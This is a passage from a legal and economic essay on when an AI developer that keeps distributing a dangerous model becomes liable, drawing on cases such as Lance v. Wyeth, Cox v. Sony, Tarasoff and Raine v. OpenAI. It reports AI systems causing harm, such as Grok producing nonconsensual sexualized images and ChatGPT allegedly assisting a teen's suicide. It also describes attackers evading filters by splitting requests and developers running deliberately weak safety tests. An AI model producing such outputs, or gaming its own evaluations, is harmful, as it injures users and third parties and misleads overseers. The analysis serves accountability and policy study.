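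The training dataset LAION-5B is an early example of a release that was withdrawn and replaced. The German nonprofit LAION had published it for researchers as a list of nearly six billion links to online images, with captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew it on December 19. On August 30, 2024, LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, and urged everyone with the old version to switch.

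LAION could repair the list, but this didn't change the image generators that companies had already trained with it. One of these was Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights anyone could download. The Stanford report recommended that, where feasible, distributors stop offering models based on it that lacked safety measures. The company Runway removed its copy from the hosting site Hugging Face in late August 2024, more than eight months after the report. Runway said it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, as planned, so the report may not have prompted the removal. Other people put a copy back on the same site.

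In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model, WizardLM-2, but soon took them down because they had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the files and begun to repost them. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had produced a false sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google kept Gemma available to developers, and the removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

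Removing weights from official pages and large hosting sites is still worthwhile, because it stops the developer from supplying new copies and makes the model harder for casual users to find, but it does little to stop a determined attacker. Removal within hours of release, when few people have the weights, may reduce their spread considerably. Removal in week ten, as in the hypothetical case, is much less likely to do so.

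Changing the license usually affects only future copies. Many open models use the Apache 2.0 license, which grants irrevocable permission to copy and modify the material. The developer can put stricter terms on its next version, but it usually can't cancel permission it has already given. Even when a license allows cancellation, cancelling it mostly influences companies that care about being sued.

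Cloud companies have more practical control. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI use takes place on these companies' computers. A cloud company can identify the customer running a dangerous model and cut off service, though this won't affect attackers with enough hardware of their own.

The developer can also publish a safer version, warn users and help defenders repair vulnerable software. It can't make anyone install the new version, and people who want the dangerous capability are among the most likely to keep the old one. For a model that finds software flaws, repairing the software may therefore do more good than trying to retrieve the weights.

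### The case against quick withdrawal

Shutting down a model can harm people who rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica science model after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. A model that customers have used for a year may be part of hospital software, emergency services or thousands of small businesses' products, and in some industries a sudden loss of service could cause deaths.

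Individuals can depend on a model too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. After many users objected, including some who were emotionally attached to the older model, the company restored it for paying customers within days. Such attachment is a reason to give users notice and help with the change, but it doesn't make the model safe. Families have sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to GPT-4o.

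Withdrawal can also take a useful tool from defenders. In a statement on cyber resilience, OpenAI argues that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have widespread access to similar tools. OpenAI sells these tools, so it benefits from this argument, but a security team halfway through repairing its software would be worse off if its model was withdrawn while attackers kept using another.

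Some customers of a restricted or withdrawn model would move to a competitor, possibly one with weaker safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a cautious company could lose business to a less cautious one and that open models could soon catch up anyway. A pause by one developer also doesn't necessarily slow its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in summer 2026, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this.

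Some outside reports will turn out to be wrong, and a developer that shut down its model after every report would soon lose its customers' trust. A sudden withdrawal can also alert attackers to the capability, as a public warning can, and they may already have the model if it is available as open weights.

These arguments are strong against automatic shutdowns but much weaker against partial restrictions. A developer can block only requests that resemble attacks, while approved security teams stay connected and ordinary customers keep their writing and programming tools. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting advanced hacking capabilities to a few organizations.

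Partial restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development* that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Filters can block legitimate security research, and attackers can evade restrictions by splitting a task into requests that look harmless separately or by stealing an approved customer's account. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a company considers keeping approved customers connected but shuts the model down completely because attackers could take over those customers' accounts. When a developer can't enforce a narrow restriction and the possible harm is catastrophic, the case for a temporary shutdown is much stronger.

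The hypothetical developer could start with small, reversible steps. On day 1 it could preserve its logs, look for accounts using a similar tool setup and prepare a filter while its engineers check the report. Once they reproduce the result on day 10, it could limit exploit-writing and long autonomous attacks to verified customers and suspend downloads of the weights. Most customers would notice little difference, and defenders could keep working. If tests showed that attackers could easily evade the limits, the developer would need to consider taking the hosted model offline until it had better safeguards.

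## When continued distribution becomes willful

If a developer restricts its model while it checks a report, a claimant will struggle to show that the developer ignored the danger. A developer that changes nothing may have been careless or may have done something worse, and the legal test for telling the two apart depends on the claim.

| Claim against the developer | What the claimant must show about the decision to continue |
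|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have restricted the model or stopped supplying it |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective and caused the harm, usually whatever the company intended |
| Punitive damages | Usually, the company consciously disregarded a serious risk that it knew about |
| Aiding and abetting a user's wrongdoing | The company consciously and culpably took part in it |
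| Contributory copyright infringement | The company encouraged infringement or supplied a service tailored to it |

Someone suing for negligence doesn't need to prove that the developer acted willfully or even knew what the model could do. The developer is negligent if it should have known and it was unreasonable to keep distributing the model. Willfulness matters mainly for punishment, some statutory penalties and holding a company responsible for other people's wrongdoing.

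### From a warning to the end of sales

A Pennsylvania case about a diet pill provides the clearest statement of when a seller must stop selling. Catherine Lance took Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of pulmonary hypertension, a disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Redux in April 1996 with a prominent warning about that disease. The FDA rejected a petition to withdraw the drug in August 1997, but a month later, after reports linking Redux to heart-valve disease, the FDA and the manufacturer, Wyeth, announced its withdrawal.

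Lance's mother, Patsy, argued that Redux was too dangerous for anyone to take, so no warning could have been enough. She did not claim that the warning was inadequate. Wyeth replied that a drug company could be liable only for impurities or poor warnings. A lower appeals court rejected the claim that Wyeth should have withdrawn the drug sooner, relying on decisions holding that manufacturers have no duty to recall products.

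The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to two. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Saylor (2014) wrote for the majority and described a duty of care that ranges from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to keeping a product off the market or ending its sales. He found the comparison with recalls unhelpful because Patsy Lance was not asking Wyeth to retrieve old tablets. In his view, a manufacturer must "cease further distribution" once it knows, or should know, that a product is too dangerous for anyone to use. A company can breach this duty by continuing to sell such a product through carelessness alone.

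The court did not find that Wyeth had done so. It assumed that the allegations were true because Wyeth had asked it to reject the claim as a matter of law. Saylor also warned that the FDA's later disapproval of the drug did not establish what Wyeth knew earlier, because new information might have emerged from ordinary use, or the withdrawal might have been a precaution. Patsy Lance alleged that Wyeth had concealed a database of consumers' illnesses from the FDA, which would be better evidence of knowledge if proved.

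The Drug and Device Law Blog (2014), which takes the industry's side, called the decision "unpalatable" and had earlier described such claims as attacks on the FDA's approval decisions. AI developers have no such approvals, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to meet the standard of being too dangerous for anyone to use, because millions of people may use it to write letters and fix spreadsheets, and security teams have good uses for the dangerous skill.

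A claimant could define the product more narrowly, as exploit-writing for anonymous customers without checks. Nobody needs exploit-writing in that form, but a court might see this definition as a way of avoiding the standard. A duty that grows with the evidence is more useful. A drug company can't disable one effect of a tablet, so the choice in *Lance* was between warning people and ending sales. The developer of a hosted model can restrict a feature, and a court that followed Saylor's reasoning could treat such restrictions as a middle option. No such rule exists yet, and *Lance* binds only courts applying Pennsylvania law.

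### What punitive damages add

Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, and they usually require more than carelessness. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a claimant must provide clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or approved the conduct.

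In the hypothetical case, what the engineers know on day 10 may be enough for an ordinary claim. Under the last requirement, though, it probably doesn't justify punitive damages in California if nobody with real authority has heard about the result. The day 30 briefing of senior management removes that obstacle. A company can't safely rely on keeping its executives uninformed, because deliberately doing so could itself be evidence of conscious disregard.

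*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a California appeal decided in 1981, illustrates this kind of evidence. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and there was evidence that the company could have reduced the danger cheaply, but managers went ahead with the design. After a Pinto caught fire and severely burned 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, a jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, which the appeals court upheld.

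The crash tests mattered because there was also an affordable remedy and evidence that senior people chose not to use it. The tests alone would have been weaker evidence, and a company that ran the same tests and then strengthened the tank would have been in a very different position.

### Liability for what users do

In the hypothetical case, the most likely attacker is a customer or someone who has downloaded the weights. A plaintiff could argue that the developer shares responsibility for that person's wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has made this argument difficult to win, most recently in a copyright case about an internet provider that kept serving customers it had been told were pirates.

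*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share songs illegally. Cox had a system of warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. It ended only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. The music companies also pointed to employees' statements that favored revenue over acting on the notices. Cox said that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified to it.

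A jury found that Cox had infringed willfully and awarded $1 billion. In March 2026 all nine justices agreed that the verdict on contributory infringement could not stand. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it promoted its software as a tool for copying music.
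- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder failed this test because people could lawfully record television programs to watch later.

Cox had done neither. Thomas counted its warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it discouraged infringement, even though the music companies thought them weak. A company is not liable for contributory infringement merely because it knows that some customers will infringe and does too little to stop them.

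Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to someone who says another company cut him off for years of piracy. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting. The law can treat a person as intending a result he knows is substantially certain, as when someone hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot somebody.

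Sotomayor still thought Cox should win, because the notices it received identified an internet connection, which a household, a hospital or a smaller internet company might share, and not the person using it. There was a similar gap in knowledge in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, where Mexico had accused gun manufacturers of helping drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers supplied the cartels.

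The difference between the two opinions would matter to the developer of a hosted model. The developer can often see which account made a request, what the customer asked for and what the model did, so it might lack the excuse that persuaded Sotomayor. Under the majority's approach, even that knowledge would not make it liable for contributory copyright infringement without inducement or a tailored service. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to also make it harder to win copyright suits against AI companies over their users' conduct.

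*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) reached a similar result under an anti-terrorism statute. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that social media companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack. They had given the group no special treatment, and their recommendation systems were too remote from this killing. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court was wary of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance" and wanted a strong showing of both assistance and knowledge.

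Jackson wrote separately in *Taamneh* that the decision was "narrow in important respects", according to the law firm Akerman. An AI model may also help a wrongdoer more than a social network does. The platforms displayed what the Islamic State had written, whereas a model that writes a working exploit supplies part of the attack. That assistance is more substantial, but a claimant would still have to show that the developer took part in the wrongdoing, and answering everyone's requests in the same way is poor evidence of that.

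### Why negligence and product claims survive

Neither *Cox* nor *Taamneh* settles whether a developer is liable for its own carelessness. Both cases concerned secondary liability, where the user is the main wrongdoer and the company is liable only if it joined in. In a negligence claim, the alleged wrong is the developer's own decision to keep supplying the model. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, but not that it wanted the attack to succeed. A strict liability claim concerns a defect in the product and also requires no intent to help a criminal.

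*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) illustrates the difference. A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the highway, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created a foreseeable risk of dangerous driving, even though the station had not taken part in the driving itself.

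An AI developer would answer that it set no such challenge and that criminals make their own choices. Courts are also reluctant to hold one person responsible for failing to control another. These arguments are stronger when a model merely saves a skilled attacker some time than when it supplies a skill the attacker lacked, as the developer had confirmed it could. If a criminal attack is the danger that should have led a reasonable developer to restrict the model, it is odd to treat the attack as a reason the developer owes nothing. Even so, a claimant would have to prove that the restriction would probably have prevented the loss.

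### Knowing about misuse and knowing about one user

A developer may know that a small share of its customers will misuse a model without knowing which ones. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure gives OpenAI a reason to improve its safeguards for everyone, but OpenAI cannot tell from it which users need help.

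Knowledge about one person can create a different duty. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

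California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood, and he then killed a child there. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A later statute generally limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

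Some lawyers propose extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies. The idea gained attention after an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff considered contacting the police, but the company decided the account did not show a credible and imminent threat. It later changed its criteria for contacting police.

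The argument for extending therapists' duty to chatbot companies is that a company may hold a fuller record of a user's plans than a therapist does, and it can end the user's access at once. The argument against is that a chatbot company has not agreed to treat anyone. It serves hundreds of millions of people, and many violent messages are fiction, jokes or passing anger. Reporting them freely would expose innocent users to the police and discourage others from seeking help, a concern Justice William Clark raised about therapists in his *Tarasoff* dissent.

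The duty is more defensible if it applies only once a trained employee has reviewed the conversation and concluded that the user seriously threatens an identifiable person. Even this narrow duty might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, since OpenAI has not said that the attacker named a victim. It would also do little about the hypothetical tester's report, which concerns what the model can do for any customer. But if the developer's staff found an account using the tester's setup against a particular hospital, they would have a specific danger to act on. Continuing to serve that account would be much harder to defend than continuing to offer the model to the public.

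### What the Raines say OpenAI knew

Both kinds of knowledge feature in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

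The Raines allege that before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, OpenAI's executives knew that the model's memory, humanlike manner and tendency to flatter would endanger minors and other vulnerable users without safeguards. According to the complaint, chief executive Sam Altman bypassed safety procedures to launch the model sooner, and staff overrode recommendations to delay. If the Raines proved this, the case would concern a danger OpenAI knew about before the release more than one it discovered later.

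The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped it. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says that self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold, though the center advised the family's lawyers and so is not an independent source. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

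It is unclear whether an automated flag gives a company knowledge. The ordinary rule covers what employees learn, and a classifier isn't an employee. If no person read the flags, the Raines could more easily argue that OpenAI should have known of the danger than that it actually knew, because OpenAI had built a system to detect it. Showing that OpenAI should have known would support a negligence claim, but for punitive damages the Raines would want evidence that managers knew the system detected such conversations and decided to let them continue.

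The family amended the complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam's death. Their lawyers said this changed the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Deliberately removing a safeguard is better evidence of willfulness than failing to invent one, but the allegation remains unproven.

Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in its answer to the suit that Adam misused ChatGPT, broke its terms of service and ignored the chatbot's repeated suggestions to seek help. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said it failed to address the claim that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market. Evidence that ChatGPT suggested getting help could support OpenAI's case that it took precautions, but it could also support the family's case if it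 shows that the system detected the danger and continued the conversation.

The courts have not decided who is right. A San Francisco court began coordinating similar cases in February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits by December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general brought separate suits against OpenAI in October.

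A related case is closer to the hypothetical because the victim was not the user. In December 2025, the estate of a woman killed in Greenwich, Connecticut, filed what Fortune (2025) described as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The suit alleges that Altman overrode safety objections and that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short. If the suit succeeds, it could help establish what a developer owes to people who never used its product.

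### Grok's image editor

A dispute over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X, left an unusually public record of what a company was told and what it did next. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the pictures were of children.

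| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 28, 2025 | Grok produces a sexualized image of two young girls, for which its account later posts an apology |
| January 2, 2026 | Reuters reports a flood of such requests. French ministers refer the matter to prosecutors, and India's technology ministry demands action within 72 hours |
| January 3 | Musk says that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it |
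| January 5 | The British regulator Ofcom contacts X urgently |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| January 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offers them to others |
| January 10–12 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | California's Attorney General opens an investigation. X says that Grok will stop editing real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too |
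| January 16 | California's Attorney General orders xAI to stop creating and distributing the illegal images |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| February 3 | Reuters reports that Grok still produces sexualized images of real people in many of its tests |

Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In tests that Reuters published in February, nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves or one another and often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

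This record would be good evidence that xAI and X knew by about January 3 that people were misusing the image editor. Musk's warning to users makes it hard to argue that the complaints had not reached anyone senior. The limits of January 9 and 14 show that the companies could restrict the feature within days. The most damaging fact is that they left it available to paying customers in the meantime, which suggests that they had a restriction and chose to apply it only to some users.

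The dates don't establish that xAI knew about any particular picture before someone complained, or that it knew in December how people would use the new button. The later tests show that the restrictions were inadequate, but xAI could have honestly believed they worked. To prove that it didn't, a claimant would want the company's internal test results from mid-January. The opening of an investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing either.

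The restrictions may have limited use as evidence in court. American evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. A claimant can still use the measure to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes this. The rule usually doesn't cover restrictions adopted before the victim's injury, so the January 9 limits could help someone whose picture Grok altered on January 12.

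Grok's ability to make sexual images was also not much of a surprise, because xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator since August 2025. The episode is therefore better evidence about continuing distribution after notice of misuse than about discovering an unexpected capability. It is still relevant to the hypothetical developer, because a company's public statements and partial fixes can date its knowledge more precisely than an expert witness could.

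### Which facts make continuing willful

Suppose the hypothetical developer is still selling the hosted model and offering the weights on day 45, more than a month after its engineers reproduced the tester's result. On day 46, a criminal uses the hosted model to shut down a hospital's computers. Five kinds of evidence would best support accusing the developer of willfulness rather than carelessness.

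| Evidence | Points toward willful continuation | Points the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced result | Engineers confirmed it on the version in use, and managers understood it | Repeat tests gave conflicting results, and managers honestly doubted the report |
| Grave harm | The company expected attacks on hospitals or other essential services | The model found only minor flaws that free tools also find |
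| Available correction | Staff had a working filter that would have affected few customers | Every known restriction failed or would have disabled important defensive work |
| Refusal to use it | Managers rejected the filter to protect revenue | Managers applied temporary limits while engineers improved the filter |
| Concealment | Staff hid the result from regulators or kept advertising the old tests | The company corrected its claims and told the people who needed to know |

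No single row is decisive. The conduct of Gree's executives, for example, fit several. When the harm would be grave, refusing a correction is usually the most revealing fact, because it shows that the developer knew of both the danger and the remedy and rejected the remedy. Concealment is nearly as revealing, since people seldom hide a result they believe is unimportant. But keeping the technical method from attackers isn't concealment in this sense if the developer has told the people who can act on it.

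Suppose that on day 30 the managers read the engineers' result and a proposal to limit exploit-writing to verified customers. They reject the proposal because a large client might leave. They also approve an advertisement quoting the old results and tell the engineers to stop testing. After the attack on the hospital, a jury could reasonably find conscious disregard. The company could face punitive damages as well as compensation, depending on state law and the proof that the limits would have prevented the attack. It probably would not have aided and abetted the criminal unless it knew about that customer's plans or had encouraged such attacks.

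Now suppose the company limits long autonomous attacks on day 10 and suspends downloads of the weights. By day 30 its managers have read the evidence, heard from a security specialist who disagrees with them, and recorded why they are keeping the hosted model available with a filter. They set a date for another test and name someone who can shut the model down if the filter fails. The criminal gets around the filter on day 46. A court might decide that the filter was inadequate and the company negligent, but the record would be strong evidence that the company had not consciously disregarded the danger.

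A written review helps the company only if it is honest and leads to action. A memo that describes the danger, calculates the lost sales and recommends doing nothing would help the hospital's lawyers more than the company. So would a series of reviews that each postpone the decision for another month while evidence of the danger grows. Temporary limits also lose their value as a defense if staff leave them unchanged after learning that attackers routinely evade them.

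If the company filters the hosted version of the model on day 10 but leaves the weights available for download until day 45, the filter is evidence that it took the danger seriously, which makes the continued downloads harder to explain. If the attacker downloaded the weights on day 40, a claimant could say that the company supplied that copy after confirming what the model could do. The company would then have to explain what benefit from the extra 30 days of downloads justified the risk.

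## Why a developer may prefer not to test, and what could change that

Most of the evidence that a company acted willfully comes from its own files. If the engineers in the hypothetical case had never reproduced the tester's result, the hospital's lawyers would have no confirmed finding to show a jury. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore prefer not to test. *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) describes the willful blindness doctrine as a way to counter this incentive, but the doctrine applies only to people who already believe that something is very probably true. It does not cover a developer who skips a test without having any particular suspicion.

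Stronger duties to disclose could make developers even less willing to test, because a company that must publish bad results has one more reason to avoid tests that might produce them.

### What a test is worth to the company that pays for it

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this effect mathematically in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm sells a different product and doesn't know the average harm, h, that one unit will cause. It can learn h by paying for a test, and the cost of testing varies from firm to firm. Buyers suffer the harm, know how risky products are in general, and pay less for one they think is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that nobody can sue.

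Let π(h) be the highest profit a firm can make when buyers believe that the harm is h. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must publish whatever it learns, and the value of testing is

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Here E[π(h)] is the average profit of a firm that tests and publishes, and π(E[h]) is the profit of a firm that doesn't test and whose buyers assume average harm.

Suppose buyers value the product at anywhere from $0 to $100, with every value equally common. A unit costs $20 to make, and the harm, h, is equally likely to be $0 or $40. At a price of p, the firm sells to a fraction (100 − p − h)/100 of potential buyers. Its best price is (120 − h)/2, for a profit of (80 − h)²/400 per potential buyer. That is $16 if buyers know the product is safe, $4 if they know it is dangerous, and $9 if nobody knows and they assume the average harm of $20. A firm that tests and publishes earns $10 on average,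 so testing is worth $1 per potential buyer.

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has found a danger or never tested. If half of firms test, out of every four firms, one publishes a good result, one hides a bad result and two have no result. The average harm among the three silent firms is $26.67, and each of them earns $7.11. Testing gives a firm an even chance of earning $16 instead of $7.11, so it is worth about $4.44. A firm whose test costs $3 will run it if it can hide a bad result, but not if it must publish one.

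Even so, allowing secrecy is not necessarily better for society. In this example, knowing the harm is worth at most $2 per potential buyer to society, so a $3 test costs more than it is worth. The firm would run it largely to avoid the suspicion that falls on silent firms. A $1.20 test would be worth running, but the firm wouldn't run it under mandatory disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better, depending on how much testing costs and how buyers respond.

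Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference in their model. The firm compensates every injured buyer, so buyers don't care about the risk. The harm becomes part of the firm's costs, so the profit formula is the same and testing is again worth $1. The danger still affects what buyers do through the price, which is $60 for a product the firm knows is safe, $80 for one it knows is dangerous and $70 for one it hasn't tested. Under negligence, firms take the care courts require, so they avoid liability and make the same choices about testing as they would if nobody could sue.

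### Victims who never bought the product

The economic model fits a drug with side effects better than an AI model that can break into servers, because the owner of a hacked server usually bought nothing from the developer. Customers may also pay more for an AI model that is good at finding flaws. If outsiders suffer all the harm and can't sue, the danger doesn't affect the developer's profit, and the developer gains nothing by learning about it under either disclosure rule.

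Learning how well a model can hack could be worth a lot, as XBOW's advertisement of its GPT-5 results suggests. A developer may therefore test eagerly for this ability but put less effort into finding out how much it would help a criminal. The developer may also want to avoid a high score, since crossing a threshold in its own safety framework can require expensive safeguards or delay a release.

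A test in the model reveals the exact harm, whereas a test of an AI system usually gives a lower bound. An AI developer can therefore run a weak test, which the firms in the model cannot do. With a low token limit and a basic harness, it can cheaply obtain a reassuring result and publish it in full. A disclosure rule that covers only results won't prevent this, so the developer would also have to publish its test setup.

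*Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) studies a manufacturer that learns about a danger after selling the product. If the manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries, it may offer to buy the product back. Suppose each unit turns out to cause $80 of expected harm, and the value owners place on keeping it is spread evenly between $20 and $120. The 60% of owners who value it at less than $80 should stop using it. But owners know the manufacturer will compensate them for any injury, so they return the product only if the buyback price exceeds its value to them.

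The manufacturer does best by offering $50, since a higher price would bring in more units but cost more for every unit returned. Only 30% of owners accept. The buyback saves the manufacturer $9 per owner, so if contacting each owner costs $12, it won't make the offer. Society would have gained $18 per owner, before the cost of contact, if everyone who should have stopped using the product had done so. Spier finds more generally that the manufacturer offers too little and makes offers too rarely.

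A post-sale duty to warn can solve this in Spier's model. The manufacturer is liable if it fails to give a warning that was worth the cost, and owners who receive a warning bear their own losses, so they stop using the product when they should. Applying the rule correctly assumes that a court knows the danger, the product's value to its users and the cost of reaching them, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions". The duty also leads manufacturers to invest less in safe design before the sale, because customers who expect a warning later will pay less for safety.

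The cost of contacting buyers varies widely. Spier describes how the retailer Williams-Sonoma traced nearly 1,000 buyers of a faulty gas grill through credit card records in 2000, offered a refund and a gift certificate, and recovered all but two grills. BernzOMatic offered $250 for heaters that had sold for $35, but an estimated 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters stayed in use.

The developer of a hosted model can reach every customer and doesn't need to buy anything back. A buyback of open weights would be pointless because someone could take the money and keep a copy. Spier's manufacturer also learns of the danger without paying for a test. If a duty to warn covers only the dangers a company knows about, it gives the company another reason not to look. The Restatement partly avoids this problem by including dangers that a seller should know about.

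### What happened with chemicals

Missing safety tests are best documented in the chemical industry. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) draws on a 1984 study in which the US National Research Council estimated how many chemicals in several categories had no toxicity information.

| Category | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and the ingredients mixed with them | 25% |
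| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals in commerce, about 48,500 in all | 76% to 82%, depending on how much companies produced |

Drugs and pesticides, which companies generally had to test before selling, have the smallest gaps in evidence. The comparison supports compulsory testing, although people swallow drugs on purpose and would probably demand more evidence about them even if testing were voluntary.

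Wagner blames much of the ignorance on the rules for proving causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must show that the chemical can cause that cancer. Most victims can't afford the studies, so a manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability. If it tests and finds a danger, it gives victims evidence against it, and even thorough testing that finds nothing doesn't reliably protect it from lawsuits. In *The Knowledge Remedy*, Lahav (2020) sees the same incentive in medical device cases and adds that a company that does run studies has reason to limit them.

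Wagner also gives reasons other than liability for the lack of testing. Testing one chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million by 1996, and rivals selling the same chemical could benefit from the results for free. A study of nine manufacturers found that managers sometimes wrongly assumed that somebody else in the company had tested a product. The figures therefore don't show how much of the ignorance was due to liability.

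Wagner also examined 43 little-studied chemicals and found that there were typically ten to a thousand times as many patents mentioning a chemical as studies of its toxicity. This suggests that lack of money for research was not the main problem, though a patent may cost much less than a safety study, and companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

Disclosure laws may have discouraged testing, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. Wagner points out that right-to-know laws require companies to report the hazards of listed chemicals, which gives them a reason to leave an unlisted chemical untested. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public studies that suggest their activities are harmful.

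Chemical companies could count on long delays before anyone fell ill. The damage from a cyberattack may appear within hours, so an AI developer has less time to profit from not knowing what its model can do. But identifying the model behind an attack can be as hard as identifying the chemical behind a cancer, and companies benefit from not knowing about a danger because it is hard to prove that their product caused the harm.

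### What is known about AI developers

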